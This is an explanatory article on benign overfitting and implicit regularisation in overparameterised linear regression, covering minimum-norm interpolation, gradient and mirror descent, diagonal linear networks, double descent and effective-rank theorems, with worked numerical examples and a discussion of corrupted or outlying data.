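# Benign overfitting and implicit regularisation in high-dimensional regression, with clean, noisy and corrupted data

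## What do benign overfitting, implicit regularisation and corrupted data mean?

Benign overfitting occurs when a statistical model fits noisy training data exactly, errors included, and still predicts new data almost as well as the best model of its kind. This goes against an old rule of statistics, that a model which fits its training data perfectly has memorised noise and will predict badly. Researchers first noticed benign overfitting in deep neural networks, then found it in much simpler methods, including linear regression, where they could prove when it happens. The name comes from Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, prefer "benign interpolation" because "overfitting" already implies bad prediction. Interpolation, here and in most of the literature,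 means fitting every training response exactly.

A model with more parameters than training examples can usually fit the data exactly in infinitely many ways, and the training algorithm determines which fit it finds. Ordinary regularisation influences the result by adding a penalty, for example on large coefficients, to the quantity that the algorithm minimises. Implicit regularisation is the algorithm's own tendency to produce some solutions rather than others, without any such penalty.

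Corrupted data are training examples with errors other than ordinary measurement noise, such as a misplaced decimal point, two swapped records, or a value an attacker planted.

### The linear model and the minimum-norm fit

Take n training examples, each with p features and one numerical response. Stack the features into an n × p matrix X and the responses into a vector y. The linear model is

y = Xθ* + ξ

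where θ* holds the coefficients of the best linear predictor and ξ holds the n errors. Write Σ for the covariance matrix of the inputs. Its eigenvalues, the covariance spectrum, are the variances of the inputs along their principal directions.

The excess risk of an estimate θ̂ is its expected squared prediction error on fresh clean data, minus that of θ*. It works out as

excess risk = (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ*).

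The excess risk is the sum, over the principal directions, of the squared error in θ̂ along each direction times the variance of the inputs in that direction. A badly wrong coefficient on a feature that hardly varies therefore adds little to the excess risk, and most of the theory of benign overfitting depends on this fact. In the strict sense, overfitting is benign when the excess risk of an exact fit to noisy data tends to zero as n grows.

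An example with one observation and two parameters shows why many exact fits exist when p > n. Suppose the input is (2, 1) and the response is 5. Any coefficients with 2θ₁ + θ₂ = 5 fit perfectly, including (2.5, 0), (0, 5) and (5, −5). For a new input (1, 3), these three predict 2.5, 15 and −10, and the training data provide no basis for choosing between them.

One natural choice is the shortest coefficient vector, the minimum-norm interpolator. Whenever the rows of X are linearly independent it has the formula

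θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

In the small case XXᵀ is the single number 2² + 1² = 5, so θ̂ = (2, 1) × 5/5 = (2, 1), with length about 2.24. Every other exact fit is this vector plus a nonzero vector at right angles to the training input, which increases the length without changing the training prediction. Gradient descent started from zero converges to θ̂, and this is the standard example of implicit regularisation.

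Putting y = Xθ* + ξ into the formula splits the estimate in two:

θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Xθ* + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ξ.

The first term is the part of the signal that the fit keeps. The matrix P = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X projects θ* onto the space spanned by the training inputs, and the part of θ* outside that space is lost. The second term is the minimum-norm fit to the noise alone. In the small case, suppose that the true coefficients are (2, 0), so that the clean response is 4 and the error is +1. The signal term is then (1.6, 0.8) and the noise term is (0.4, 0.2). If both features have variance 1, the distortion of the signal adds 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.8 to the excess risk, and the fitted noise adds 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.2.

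In general, for errors with mean zero and variance σ², the excess risk averaged over the noise is the sum of

bias = (θ* − Pθ*)ᵀ Σ (θ* − Pθ*)

variance = σ² · trace[(XXᵀ)⁻¹ XΣXᵀ (XXᵀ)⁻¹].

Bias here is the error from losing signal, and variance is the error from fitting noise. Bartlett and colleagues base their proof on this split. In *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?*, Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk (2021) average over the training inputs as well as the noise, as older textbooks do, so some of the lost signal counts as variance.

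### Why statisticians distrusted exact fits

In the classical view, choosing the number of parameters in a model means trading bias against variance. A model with too few parameters misses real patterns, so its bias is high. Each extra parameter lowers the bias but lets the model fit more of the random variation in its sample, so the variance rises. Test error plotted against the number of parameters is therefore U-shaped, and the statistician tries to find the minimum. A model that fits noisy data exactly is far up the right-hand side of the curve, where test error is high. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) quotes textbook advice based on this view. One textbook's objection to a procedure was that it might interpolate the data and so was "not a reasonable estimate". According to another, very widely used textbook, models with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

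Statistical learning theory gave this intuition a mathematical form. Its central results bound the gap between training error and test error by a quantity of the order of √(capacity/n), where capacity measures how flexibly a class of models can fit arbitrary data. Such a bound is useless for an exact fit to noisy data. The training error is zero and the test error cannot fall below the noise level, so the gap is at least as large as the noise however much data there is. This does not prove that exact fits must fail. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the theorems give conditions under which good prediction is guaranteed for all possible data distributions, and a model may predict well on a particular distribution without that guarantee.

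In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image-recognition networks on images with random labels. On CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, a network with about 1.65 million weights still reached 100% training accuracy. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what random guessing would give. Trained on the true labels, the same network reached 85.75% test accuracy without any explicit regulariser, and 89.05% with data augmentation and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes. When the researchers randomised only some of the CIFAR10 labels, the networks still fitted all the training labels, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

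So a network can be flexible enough to memorise pure noise and still predict well when trained on meaningful labels. Its capacity is the same in both cases, so capacity cannot explain the difference in how well it predicts. However, the true labels of photographs contain few mistakes, so a network can fit them perfectly without fitting much noise. Belkin notes that some refined versions of the classical bounds might still have applied in that case.

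Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, addressed that loophole by adding known amounts of noise. They used kernel machines, which predict with a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and each training input. This amounts to linear regression on a very large, often infinite, set of features. The minimum-norm exact fit has weights K⁻¹y, where the matrix K of similarities between training inputs replaces XXᵀ. In one artificial problem with two overlapping classes, where no classifier can get below about 15.9% error, the accuracy of the exact fit stayed within 5% of the optimum, even with added label noise. In another, with well-separated classes, adding 1% label noise increased the norm of the solution more than tenfold, but the error stayed at the best achievable level. Even with 80% of labels corrupted, the exact fits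 performed well above chance.

That last figure needs careful reading because "corrupted" meant relabelled at random. In a two-class problem, half of the relabelled examples kept their correct label, so about 40% of all labels were wrong. The best possible test error is then about 40%, and random guessing gives 50%. A classical bound would have to fall between the two to be informative, and Belkin knows of no general bound that tight. The experiment is weaker evidence about outliers, because a label could only be −1 or +1, never an extreme value, and the relabelling did not depend on the inputs.

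In the same paper, Belkin, Ma and Mandal object to the term "implicit regularisation" because a method that fits exactly gives up no accuracy on the training data. They prefer "inductive bias". Zhang and colleagues do describe the algorithm as implicitly regularising, and this broader usage has persisted.

### Double descent

If exact fits can predict well, the U-shaped curve must be incomplete. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) extended it in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. They fitted 10,000 images of handwritten digits using random features (fixed wave-like functions of the image, with randomly drawn frequencies) and varied the number of features, always taking the minimum-norm solution when several fitted equally well. As the number of features grew, test error fell, then rose to a peak where it equalled the number of examples. At the peak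 the model could not classify at all. Beyond it the error fell again and ended below the lowest point of the U. They called this shape the double descent curve and also found it in small neural networks and ensembles of decision trees.

The peak near p = n comes from the inverse in the formula for θ̂. With one example and one parameter, θ̂ = y/x, so the noise contributes ξ/x, which is enormous when x is near zero. With one example and many features of variance 1, the noise contributes a vector of squared length ξ²/‖x‖². Since ‖x‖² is close to p, this contribution shrinks as features are added. For Gaussian features that all have variance 1, the average variance term is exactly σ²n/(p − n − 1) when p exceeds n + 1. With n = 1,000 and σ² = 1, it is about 111 at p = 1,010, about 1 at p = 2,000, and 0.1 at p = 11,000.

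Extra parameters of this kind also reduce the signal, because the minimum-norm fit spreads the signal as thinly as it spreads the noise. In the same equal-variance model, the fit loses on average a share 1 − n/p of the signal, or 91% at p = 11,000. For the fit to absorb the noise and keep the signal, the inputs need unequal variances, with a few high-variance directions that carry the signal and a great many low-variance ones among which the noise can spread. Bartlett and colleagues make "a great many" precise with two quantities called effective ranks.

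Double descent is therefore a claim about how test error changes as p grows, whereas benign overfitting is the claim that a particular exact fit is nearly optimal. Dar and colleagues show the difference in a simulation with 32 training examples in which most of the signal lies outside the high-variance directions. The test error peaks at p = 32 and then falls again, but a small model that does not interpolate has the lowest error.

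The curve had precedents before 2018. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites related work going back to a 1989 paper on learning with the pseudo-inverse, the matrix operation behind the minimum-norm fit. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues suggest that others missed the curve because classical studies used a small, fixed set of features, and because penalties and early stopping flatten the peak. Some of their evidence is open to dispute. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, a 2023 critique by Curth and others argues that the curve becomes U-shaped again for several of the methods when effective parameters are counted better, though the critique does not address deep learning. The formula above produces the peak in linear regression directly, so that peak does not depend on this argument.

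### Kinds of corruption

The errors in ξ can be bad in several ways, and results that hold for one kind often fail for another.

Ordinary noise has mean zero for every input and light tails, meaning large errors are extremely rare. The errors are usually assumed to be subgaussian, with tails no heavier than those of some normal distribution. Among 1,000 normally distributed errors, the largest is usually between three and four standard deviations.

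Heavy-tailed noise is also independent across examples and involves no tampering, but its large values are far more common. For example, Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom has a finite variance but an infinite third absolute moment. The Cauchy distribution does not have a finite variance.

When the data contain outliers, we can write ξ = w + o, where w is ordinary noise and o is zero except on the corrupted examples, where it can be arbitrarily large. Random outliers, called oblivious in the literature, have positions and sizes that are independent of the inputs. For example, a sensor may occasionally return garbage regardless of what it is measuring. Adversarial outliers come from someone who sees all the inputs and responses before choosing which examples to alter and how. This person can align the errors with the inputs so that they imitate a signal, which random outliers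 do only by chance.

A widely used model between these two is Huber contamination, which Peter Huber proposed in 1964. Each example comes from the clean distribution D with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary distribution Q with probability ε, so the data follow the mixture (1 − ε)D + εQ. Unlike random outliers, examples from Q can link responses to inputs in a misleading way. An adversary could also single out the most informative clean examples and destroy them, but Huber contamination rules this out because Q is fixed before the sample is drawn.

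The effect of corruption also depends on whether it is in the response or the input. A corrupted response leaves X unchanged and adds to the noise, shifting the minimum-norm fit by Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹o. Doubling the outlier therefore doubles the shift in θ̂. A corrupted input changes X itself, and its effect is generally nonlinear. In the two-parameter case, recording the input as (200, 1) instead of (2, 1), with the response still 5, changes the fit from (2, 1) to roughly (0.025, 0.0001). The model loses nearly all the signal but still fits its one example perfectly.

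Statisticians summarise the worst case by the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of corrupted examples that can push an estimator arbitrarily far. The breakdown point of the average of n numbers is 1/n, the lowest possible, because changing one number can move the average any distance. For the median it is about one half. The minimum-norm interpolator is linear in y, so its breakdown point is also 1/n. In the small case, changing the response from 5 to 5,000 moves the fit from (2, 1) to (2,000, 1,000).

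The breakdown point allows outliers of unlimited size, so it doesn't measure how much harm a moderate one does. The noise energy ‖ξ‖²/n, which is the average squared error in the training responses with outliers included, does depend on their size. If ordinary noise has variance 1 and 1% of responses are off by 10 on top of that noise, the noise energy roughly doubles, to 2. If they are off by 100, it is about 101. Whether a fit can absorb that much error depends on how thinly it spreads the error, which is also what makes ordinary noise harmless.

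The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues does not cover such cases. It assumes that every training example comes from the same distribution as the test data, and that the errors are subgaussian with mean zero given the input. Large outliers make the subgaussian assumption less plausible, and an adversary also breaks the zero-mean assumption. An interpolating model fits every response exactly, including the outliers. It is therefore unclear how much of the theory still holds when some of the data are wrong.

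## Which of the many perfect fits does gradient descent find?

Gradient descent lowers a loss by repeatedly stepping against its slope. Every exact fit has a squared loss of zero, so which one it reaches depends on the starting point and the form of the steps. If it starts at zero, it converges to the minimum-norm interpolator.

### Why the run ends at the minimum-norm fit

Write the loss as ½‖y − Xθ‖² and the step size as η. The update is

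θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + ηXᵀ(y − Xθₜ).

The vector y − Xθₜ holds the residuals, one for each example. Multiplying it by Xᵀ gives a sum of the training inputs, each weighted by its residual. Every step therefore adds a combination of training inputs to the estimate, so if gradient descent starts from zero, θₜ = Xᵀaₜ for some vector aₜ of n weights. The iterates stay in the span of the inputs, an n-dimensional subspace of the p-dimensional space of coefficients.

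Only one exact fit lies in that subspace. If there were two, they would give the same training predictions, so their difference d would satisfy Xd = 0 and be orthogonal to every training input. But d would also be a linear combination of training inputs, so it would be orthogonal to itself and therefore zero. Writing the fit as Xᵀa and solving XXᵀa = y gives Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, the minimum-norm interpolator θ̂.

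Each step multiplies the residual vector by I − ηXXᵀ, where η is the step size. If the rows of X are linearly independent, the residuals shrink to zero for any positive η below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of XXᵀ, so gradient descent converges to an exact fit. In the earlier example, with input (2, 1) and response 5, XXᵀ is 5. A step size of 0.1 halves the residual each time, and the first three estimates are (1, 0.5), (1.5, 0.75) and (1.75, 0.875), approaching (2, 1). A run that stops early ends at a different point in the same span.

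Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) give the span argument in this form in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*. The result is older, and *A Unified Approach to Controlling Implicit Regularization via Mirror Descent* (2023) traces it to work by Engl and others. The argument also covers stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a random subset of the examples, because each step is still a combination of inputs. It covers momentum too if training starts from zero, since momentum only adds a multiple of the previous step. Methods that rescale each coordinate separately, such as AdaGrad and Adam, leave the span, so the proof does not apply to them.

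### What a nonzero start changes

If the run starts at θ₀, the steps still lie in the span, so the difference θₜ − θ₀ does too. The limit is the exact fit nearest to θ₀ in Euclidean distance:

θ∞ = θ̂ + (I − P)θ₀,

where P is the same projection as before. Training overwrites the part of θ₀ inside the span and leaves the rest untouched. In the small example, a start at (1, 0) ends at (2.2, 0.6). A start at (0, 5) already fits and never moves.

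When p is much larger than n, the final fit keeps most of the starting vector θ₀. If θ₀ is random with no preferred direction, the fit keeps on average a share 1 − n/p of its squared length. The fit loses the same share of the signal when all features have equal variance. Starting at θ₀ instead of zero changes the error from lost signal from (I − P)θ* to (I − P)(θ* − θ₀), so a start close to θ* reduces this error and a large random start usually increases it. The error from fitted noise stays the same.

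### The loss does not affect the limit

The proof used the squared loss only to show that the residuals go to zero. The gradient of any other differentiable loss on the predictions is still a combination of training inputs, with different weights, so the result can be stated more generally.

*Lemma (loss independence).* Let the rows of X be linearly independent. If a method starts from zero, each of its steps is a linear combination of training inputs, and all the training residuals tend to zero, then its iterates converge to the minimum-norm interpolator θ̂, whatever the loss.

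The proof again uses θₜ = Xᵀaₜ. The residuals tend to zero, so XXᵀaₜ tends to y. Since XXᵀ is invertible, aₜ tends to (XXᵀ)⁻¹y, so θₜ tends to θ̂.

Gunasekar and colleagues state the result for losses with a unique finite root, meaning that the loss on an example reaches its minimum only when the prediction equals the response. One of their examples is the Huber loss, which statisticians use to limit the influence of outliers. It is quadratic for small residuals and grows only linearly for large ones. If the response in the earlier small example is changed from 5 to 5,000, gradient descent on the squared loss with a step size of 0.1 brings the residual below 1 in 13 steps. With a Huber loss that becomes linear at a residual of 1, the prediction rises by only 0.5 per step, so reaching the same residual takes about 10,000 steps. Both runs converge to the same fit, (2,000, 1,000). Giving the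 suspect example a small positive weight also slows the run without changing its limit.

A robust loss can therefore change the final estimate only if at least one residual does not go to zero. This can happen with the truncated squared loss, which is constant beyond some threshold. Gunasekar and colleagues list it among the losses with a unique finite root, and its zero-loss solutions are the same exact fits. However, its slope is zero at large residuals, so with a threshold of 100 and a response of 5,000, gradient descent from zero would never take a step, and the lemma's condition fails. The condition also fails for the logistic loss used in classification, which has no finite minimum. With that loss, the coefficients grow without limit and only their direction converges.

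### Mirror descent

Mirror descent replaces Euclidean distance with another measure. The user chooses a strictly convex function ψ of the coefficients, called the potential, and applies the gradient step to ∇ψ(θ) instead of θ:

∇ψ(θₜ₊₁) = ∇ψ(θₜ) − η∇L(θₜ),

where L is the loss. The span argument now applies to the transformed coefficients: ∇ψ(θₜ) − ∇ψ(θ₀) is always a combination of training inputs. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that if the run reaches an exact fit, it is the one with the smallest Bregman divergence from the start,

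D(θ, θ₀) = ψ(θ) − ψ(θ₀) − ⟨∇ψ(θ₀), θ − θ₀⟩.

D(θ, θ₀) is the gap between ψ at θ and the straight-line approximation to ψ made at θ₀. If θ∞ is the limit and θ′ is any other exact fit, then θ′ − θ∞ is at right angles to all the training inputs. The cross term therefore vanishes, which gives a counterpart of Pythagoras' theorem, D(θ′, θ₀) = D(θ∞, θ₀) + D(θ′, θ∞). The last term is positive, so θ∞ is the exact fit with the smallest D(θ, θ₀). If the run starts at the minimum of ψ, θ∞ is also the exact fit with the smallest ψ. As with gradient descent, any loss with a unique finite root gives the same limit.

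With ψ(θ) = ½‖θ‖², mirror descent is ordinary gradient descent. With the entropy potential, Σ(θᵢ log θᵢ − θᵢ), which is defined for positive coefficients, each step multiplies the coefficients instead of adding to them, because the potential's gradient is log θ. A coefficient that starts small therefore stays small unless its feature is strongly useful. From (0.01, 0.01) in the small example, gradient descent ends at about (2.00, 1.00) and entropy mirror descent at about (2.42, 0.16). The second fit is close to (2.5, 0), which has the smallest ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute coefficients) of all the exact fits.

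Some changes of geometry have no such simple description. Steepest descent, which measures the length of each step in a chosen norm, does not always find the exact fit closest to the start in that norm. Gunasekar and colleagues give a counterexample that holds even with infinitesimal steps. Natural gradient descent, a close relative of mirror descent, ends at different exact fits for different step sizes.

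### Diagonal linear networks

Ordinary gradient descent can behave like mirror descent if the model's coefficients are written differently. A diagonal linear network makes the same linear predictions as before but writes its coefficients as

θ = u∘u − v∘v,

where ∘ multiplies vectors entry by entry. Training adjusts u and v. It cannot start from u = v = 0, where the gradient vanishes, so every entry of both vectors starts at some α > 0. The coefficients θ still start at zero.

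With infinitesimal steps, an idealisation called gradient flow, we can solve for the path. Let R(t) be the sum of the residuals over time up to t. Each entry of u grows at a rate proportional to its own size, so u(t) = α exp(2XᵀR(t)), and likewise v(t) = α exp(−2XᵀR(t)). Subtracting the squares gives

θ(t) = 2α² sinh(4XᵀR(t)).

The transformed coefficients arcsinh(θᵢ/2α²) therefore stay in the span of the training inputs, exactly as in mirror descent. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, found the potential that goes with this transformation. If the flow reaches an exact fit, that fit minimises

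Q(θ) = α² Σ q(θᵢ/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

When α is large, the ratios θᵢ/α² are small and q(z) is close to z²/4, so the limit is the ordinary minimum-norm interpolator. When α is small, q(z) grows like |z| log|z|. The logarithm is then nearly the same for all sizeable coefficients, and Q is roughly proportional to the ℓ1 norm. For the small example, the formula gives these limits:

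| Starting value α | Limit (θ₁, θ₂) | ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (2.000, 1.000) | 3.000 |
| 1 | (2.038, 0.925) | 2.962 |
| 0.1 | (2.422, 0.155) | 2.578 |
| 0.01 | (2.492, 0.016) | 2.508 |

For values of α between the extremes, Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Closed-form ℓr norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression*, matched each α to an exponent between 1 (the ℓ1 norm) and 2 (the Euclidean norm). In their experiments, the norms of the trained networks changed with the number of examples in much the same way as the norms of explicit minimum-norm fits with the matching exponent. The loss is again secondary, because changing it alters R(t) but not the sinh formula. For example, *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026) trains these networks on a square-root loss and still uses α to move between the ℓ1 and Euclidean geometries. Whether the ℓ1 fit or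 the Euclidean one predicts better depends on the signal and the noise.

Deeper diagonal networks replace the squares with D-th powers, where D is the number of layers. Adding a penalty on the squared weights would favour sparser solutions as D grows. Woodworth and colleagues found that without the penalty, gradient descent from small, equal initial weights favours the fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm at every depth from two upwards.

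For other starting weights, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, showed that three or more layers lead to a modified ℓ1 norm, whose weights differ between features and between positive and negative coefficients. The paper attributes these differences to the time a coefficient takes to grow from almost zero to a noticeable size, which is a distance divided by a speed. The distance depends on the network's starting weights for that feature, and the speed depends on how strongly the feature correlates with the current residuals. The feature with the shortest time becomes active first, the network refits with the active features, and then another feature becomes active. A feature with a long distance therefore has a larger weight in the norm.

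### How small does the start have to be?

No network starts at exactly α = 0, so it matters how quickly the limit approaches the minimum-ℓ1 fit as the start shrinks. Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, gave the first lower bounds on the distance, along with upper bounds that shrink at the same rate. Let s = αᴰ be the starting value of each entry of the two powers, and assume that the minimum-ℓ1 fit is unique. For small s, the ℓ1 distance between the network's limit and that fit is proportional to

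s^(1−ρ) for two layers, and s for three or more,

up to constants that do not depend on s.

The number ρ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how close the minimum-ℓ1 fit is to being non-unique. If a change of coefficients leaves the training predictions unchanged but reduces the total size of the nonzero coefficients, it must make some of the zero coefficients nonzero. The largest possible ratio of that reduction to the total size of the newly nonzero coefficients is ρ. In the small example, the only changes that preserve the predictions are multiples of (−1, 2), so ρ = ½. The predicted distance for two layers is then proportional to √s, which is α. This matches the table, where reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the second coefficient about tenfold. At s = 0.0001, the second coefficient is 0.016 with two layers and about 0.0007 with three.

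Noise makes the difference between depths much larger. An exact fit to noisy data needs many more nonzero coefficients, which tends to push ρ towards 1. If ρ = 0.9, reducing the distance tenfold in a two-layer network means making s ten billion times smaller. With three or more layers, a tenfold smaller s is enough once s is small. Extra layers help further because the constant in front of s contains the factor

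(1 − ρ)^(−D/(D−2)) − (1 + ρ)^(−D/(D−2)),

which at ρ = 0.9 is about 1,000 for three layers and 19 for nine.

Matt and Stöger tested this with 60 examples, 300 features and a true coefficient vector with five nonzero entries. Without noise, the two-layer limit approached the minimum-ℓ1 fit quickly. When the noise was 3% to 40% as long as the clean response vector, ρ was close to 1 and the approach was slow. At 3% noise, the limits for three or more layers estimated the true coefficients about as well as the minimum-ℓ1 fit, while the two-layer limit was less accurate even at s = 10⁻⁷. Matt and Stöger computed these limits by mirror descent with the known potential, so the results do not measure how long a network would take to train. Training from a small start can be slow because, as Woodworth and colleagues point out, the weights begin near a saddle point at zero, where the gradient is tiny.

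### Finite steps and random batches

The formulas for diagonal networks assume infinitesimal steps. According to *Mirrorless Mirror Descent* (2020), the potential of true mirror descent determines its limit even when the steps are finite. But gradient descent on u and v only approximates mirror descent on θ, so its step size affects the limit.

In *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026) measured this effect for any number of layers. They wrote each gradient step as a mirror descent step plus an error of order η², where η is the step size. Over a whole run, the errors add up to a vector whose length is at most proportional to the largest step size. The network converges to the limit that gradient flow would have reached from a slightly different start. Earlier comparable results for deep networks needed exponentially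 small steps.

The shifted start now differs between coefficients. With three or more layers, gradient descent from a small start therefore converges to a solution that nearly minimises a weighted ℓ1 norm, even if all the weights began equal. The shift is largest for the coefficients that moved most during training, and it can make the norm penalise them more heavily, so Bartolomaeus and Rauhut do not think it directly promotes sparsity. In experiments with 20 noiseless examples, 100 features and three nonzero coefficients, the shift grew linearly with the step size, as the theory predicts. Training also converged at step sizes larger than the theorem allows.

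They proved the same kind of result for stochastic gradient descent, which converges with probability one even with batches of one example. That proof covers only networks of the form θ = u∘u∘…∘u, whose coefficients cannot be negative, and requires an exact fit with no negative coefficients. They expect it to extend to differences of two such products. They proved the result for these differences under full gradient descent, requiring only that some exact fit exists. One always does when p > n and the inputs are linearly independent, however large the errors in the responses.

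## When can a model fit noisy data exactly and still predict well?

Gradient descent started from zero converges to the minimum-norm interpolator, no matter how noisy the responses are. Whether that interpolator predicts well depends mostly on the covariance spectrum of the inputs and where the signal lies within it.

### A running example

A hypothetical training set has n = 1,000 examples, each with 10 strong features of variance 1 and 100,000 weak features of variance 0.001. All features are independent and normally distributed. Only the strong features affect the response, so θ* is zero on the weak ones and the clean response has variance ‖θ*‖². The noise has variance σ².

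Split X into a 1,000 × 10 matrix S of strong features and a 1,000 × 100,000 matrix W of weak ones. Then

XXᵀ = SSᵀ + WWᵀ.

Each diagonal entry of WWᵀ is a sum of 100,000 squared weak features and comes to 100, give or take about 0.4. The other entries multiply the weak features of two different examples. They average zero and have a typical size of 0.3. All the eigenvalues of WWᵀ lie between about 81 and 121, so WWᵀ is roughly 100·I. Putting this into the formula for the minimum-norm fit gives its coefficients on the strong features:

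θ̂ₛ ≈ Sᵀ(SSᵀ + 100·I)⁻¹y = (SᵀS + 100·I)⁻¹Sᵀy.

This is the formula for ridge regression on the strong features alone, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty, here 100‖θ‖². The weak features have the effect of this penalty, although the objective doesn't include one. *Getting Better from Worse* (2020) restates a general version of this result, which Kobak and colleagues proved: adding q pure-noise features of variance μ/q has the same regularising effect as a ridge penalty of μ. Here q is 100,000 and μ is 100.

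Since SᵀS is close to 1,000·I, the fit shrinks each strong coefficient to about 1,000/1,100 of its true value. This is a loss of about 9%, so the squared bias is about 0.008‖θ*‖².

Ridge regression on the strong features would leave most of the noise unfitted, and the weak features fit that remainder exactly. If one training response has an error of 1, the fit adds roughly 1/100 times that example's weak feature vector to the weak coefficients. The inner product of that vector with itself is 100, so the prediction for the same example changes by 100/100 = 1, which reproduces the error. Its inner product with a new example's weak feature vector is about 0.3, so the new prediction changes by about 0.003. A thousand independent errors of standard deviation σ change a new prediction by about 0.1σ, which adds 0.01σ² to the excess risk. Noise also shifts the strong coefficients, as it would in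 any regression with ten parameters, and this adds about 0.008σ².

The table compares this fit with ordinary least squares for someone who knows which ten features matter, and with the minimum-norm fit when all 100,000 features have variance 1.

| Fit | Error from lost signal | Error from fitted noise |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, 10 strong features only | 0 | 0.010σ² |
| Minimum norm, running example | 0.008‖θ*‖² | 0.018σ² |
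| Minimum norm, 100,000 equal features | 0.99‖θ*‖² | 0.010σ² |

With equal features, the noise does even less harm, but the fit loses 99% of the signal and is only slightly more accurate than predicting zero every time.

Benign overfitting in the strict sense concerns a limit, and the running example is a single case. We can extend the example to a limit by letting n grow and adding more weak features while keeping their total variance at 100. With n = 10,000 and ten million weak features of variance 0.00001, the squared bias falls to about 0.0001‖θ*‖² and the noise adds about 0.002σ² to the prediction error.

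### Effective ranks

Real spectra rarely have two clean levels, so a general theorem needs a rule for separating strong directions from weak ones. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, and let Tₖ = λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + … be the total variance left after the first k. Bartlett and colleagues define two effective ranks:

rₖ = Tₖ / λₖ₊₁

Rₖ = Tₖ² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …).

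rₖ is the total variance in the remaining directions divided by the largest variance among them. Rₖ depends on all the remaining variances and always lies between rₖ and rₖ². Both equal the number of remaining directions if those directions have the same variance, and both are smaller otherwise. In the running example, r₀ = 110/1 = 110 and r₉ = 101, whereas r₁₀ = 100/0.001 = 100,000 and R₁₀ is also 100,000.

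The split comes at

k* = the smallest k with rₖ ≥ bn,

where b is a constant greater than 1. The reason for this rule is that the weak part of XXᵀ must behave like a multiple of the identity, as WWᵀ did above. Bartlett and colleagues show that its eigenvalues lie, up to constant factors, between Tₖ − nλₖ₊₁ and Tₖ + nλₖ₊₁. If Tₖ is much larger than nλₖ₊₁, which means that rₖ is much larger than n, all of them are of the order of Tₖ. In the running example k* is 10 for any b up to 100.

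### The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues

Write R* for Rₖ at k = k*. If k* is less than a certain constant fraction of n, then with probability at least 1 − δ the minimum-norm interpolator satisfies

excess risk ≤ c‖θ*‖²λ₁ · max{√(r₀/n), r₀/n, √(log(1/δ)/n)} + c·log(1/δ)·σ²(k*/n + n/R*),

and its expected excess risk satisfies

expected excess risk ≥ (σ²/c)(k*/n + n/R*).

If k* is larger than that fraction of n, the expected excess risk is at least σ²/c, so overfitting is not benign. The constants depend only on how light the tails of the inputs are. In the upper bound, σ² is the subgaussian scale of the noise, and in the lower bound it is the smallest variance of the noise given the input. The two are equal for normal noise with constant variance.

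The bracket k*/n + n/R* in both bounds measures the error added by fitting the noise. Each strong direction adds about σ²/n, the usual error from estimating one parameter from n examples. In a weak direction of variance λᵢ, the noise coefficient has a variance of about nλᵢσ²/T², where T is the total weak variance. Multiplying by λᵢ and summing over the weak directions gives σ²n/R*. For the running example, the bracket is 10/1,000 + 1,000/100,000 = 0.02, close to the 0.018 found above.

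The first term of the upper bound, which covers the lost signal, is much less precise. In the running example r₀/n is 0.11 and its square root is 0.33, so even with c = 1 the bound is 0.33‖θ*‖², about forty times the true value. The bound still separates the two spectra in the table correctly, since with 100,000 equal features r₀/n is 100, far too large to guarantee anything. A further lower bound shows that the lack of a guarantee is more than a weakness of the proof. If r₀ exceeds a constant times n·log(1 + r₀), then for normal inputs and a suitable noise level, for any given length there is a θ* of that length for which the excess risk is at least a constant times ‖θ*‖²λ₁.

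Bartlett and colleagues call a sequence of covariance matrices benign if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R* all tend to zero. These conditions require many more directions than examples and a total variance that is small relative to n. Their theorem also makes assumptions about the noise and requires the inputs' components along their principal directions to be independent after rescaling.

### Which spectra are benign?

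The variances must fall slowly enough for the noise to spread harmlessly, but fast enough to keep the total variance small. Bartlett and colleagues work out two cases that meet these conditions in different ways.

In the first, the inputs have infinitely many dimensions and a fixed covariance matrix, and only n grows. For variances of the form

λₖ = k^(−α) · log^(−β)(k + 1),

overfitting is benign only if α = 1 and β > 1. If α = 1 and β ≤ 1, or if α < 1, the total variance is infinite. If α > 1, the variances fall too fast. With λₖ = 1/k², for instance, Tₖ is about 1/k and rₖ about k. Reaching rₖ ≥ bn therefore takes about bn strong directions, and the cost of noise never falls below a constant.

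Even in the narrow benign range, the error from noise falls very slowly as n grows. With α = 1 and β = 2, rₖ is about k·log k, so k* is of order n/log n and R* is of order n·log n. The two parts of the error, k*/n and n/R*, therefore both shrink like 1/log n, and going from a thousand examples to a million only halves them.

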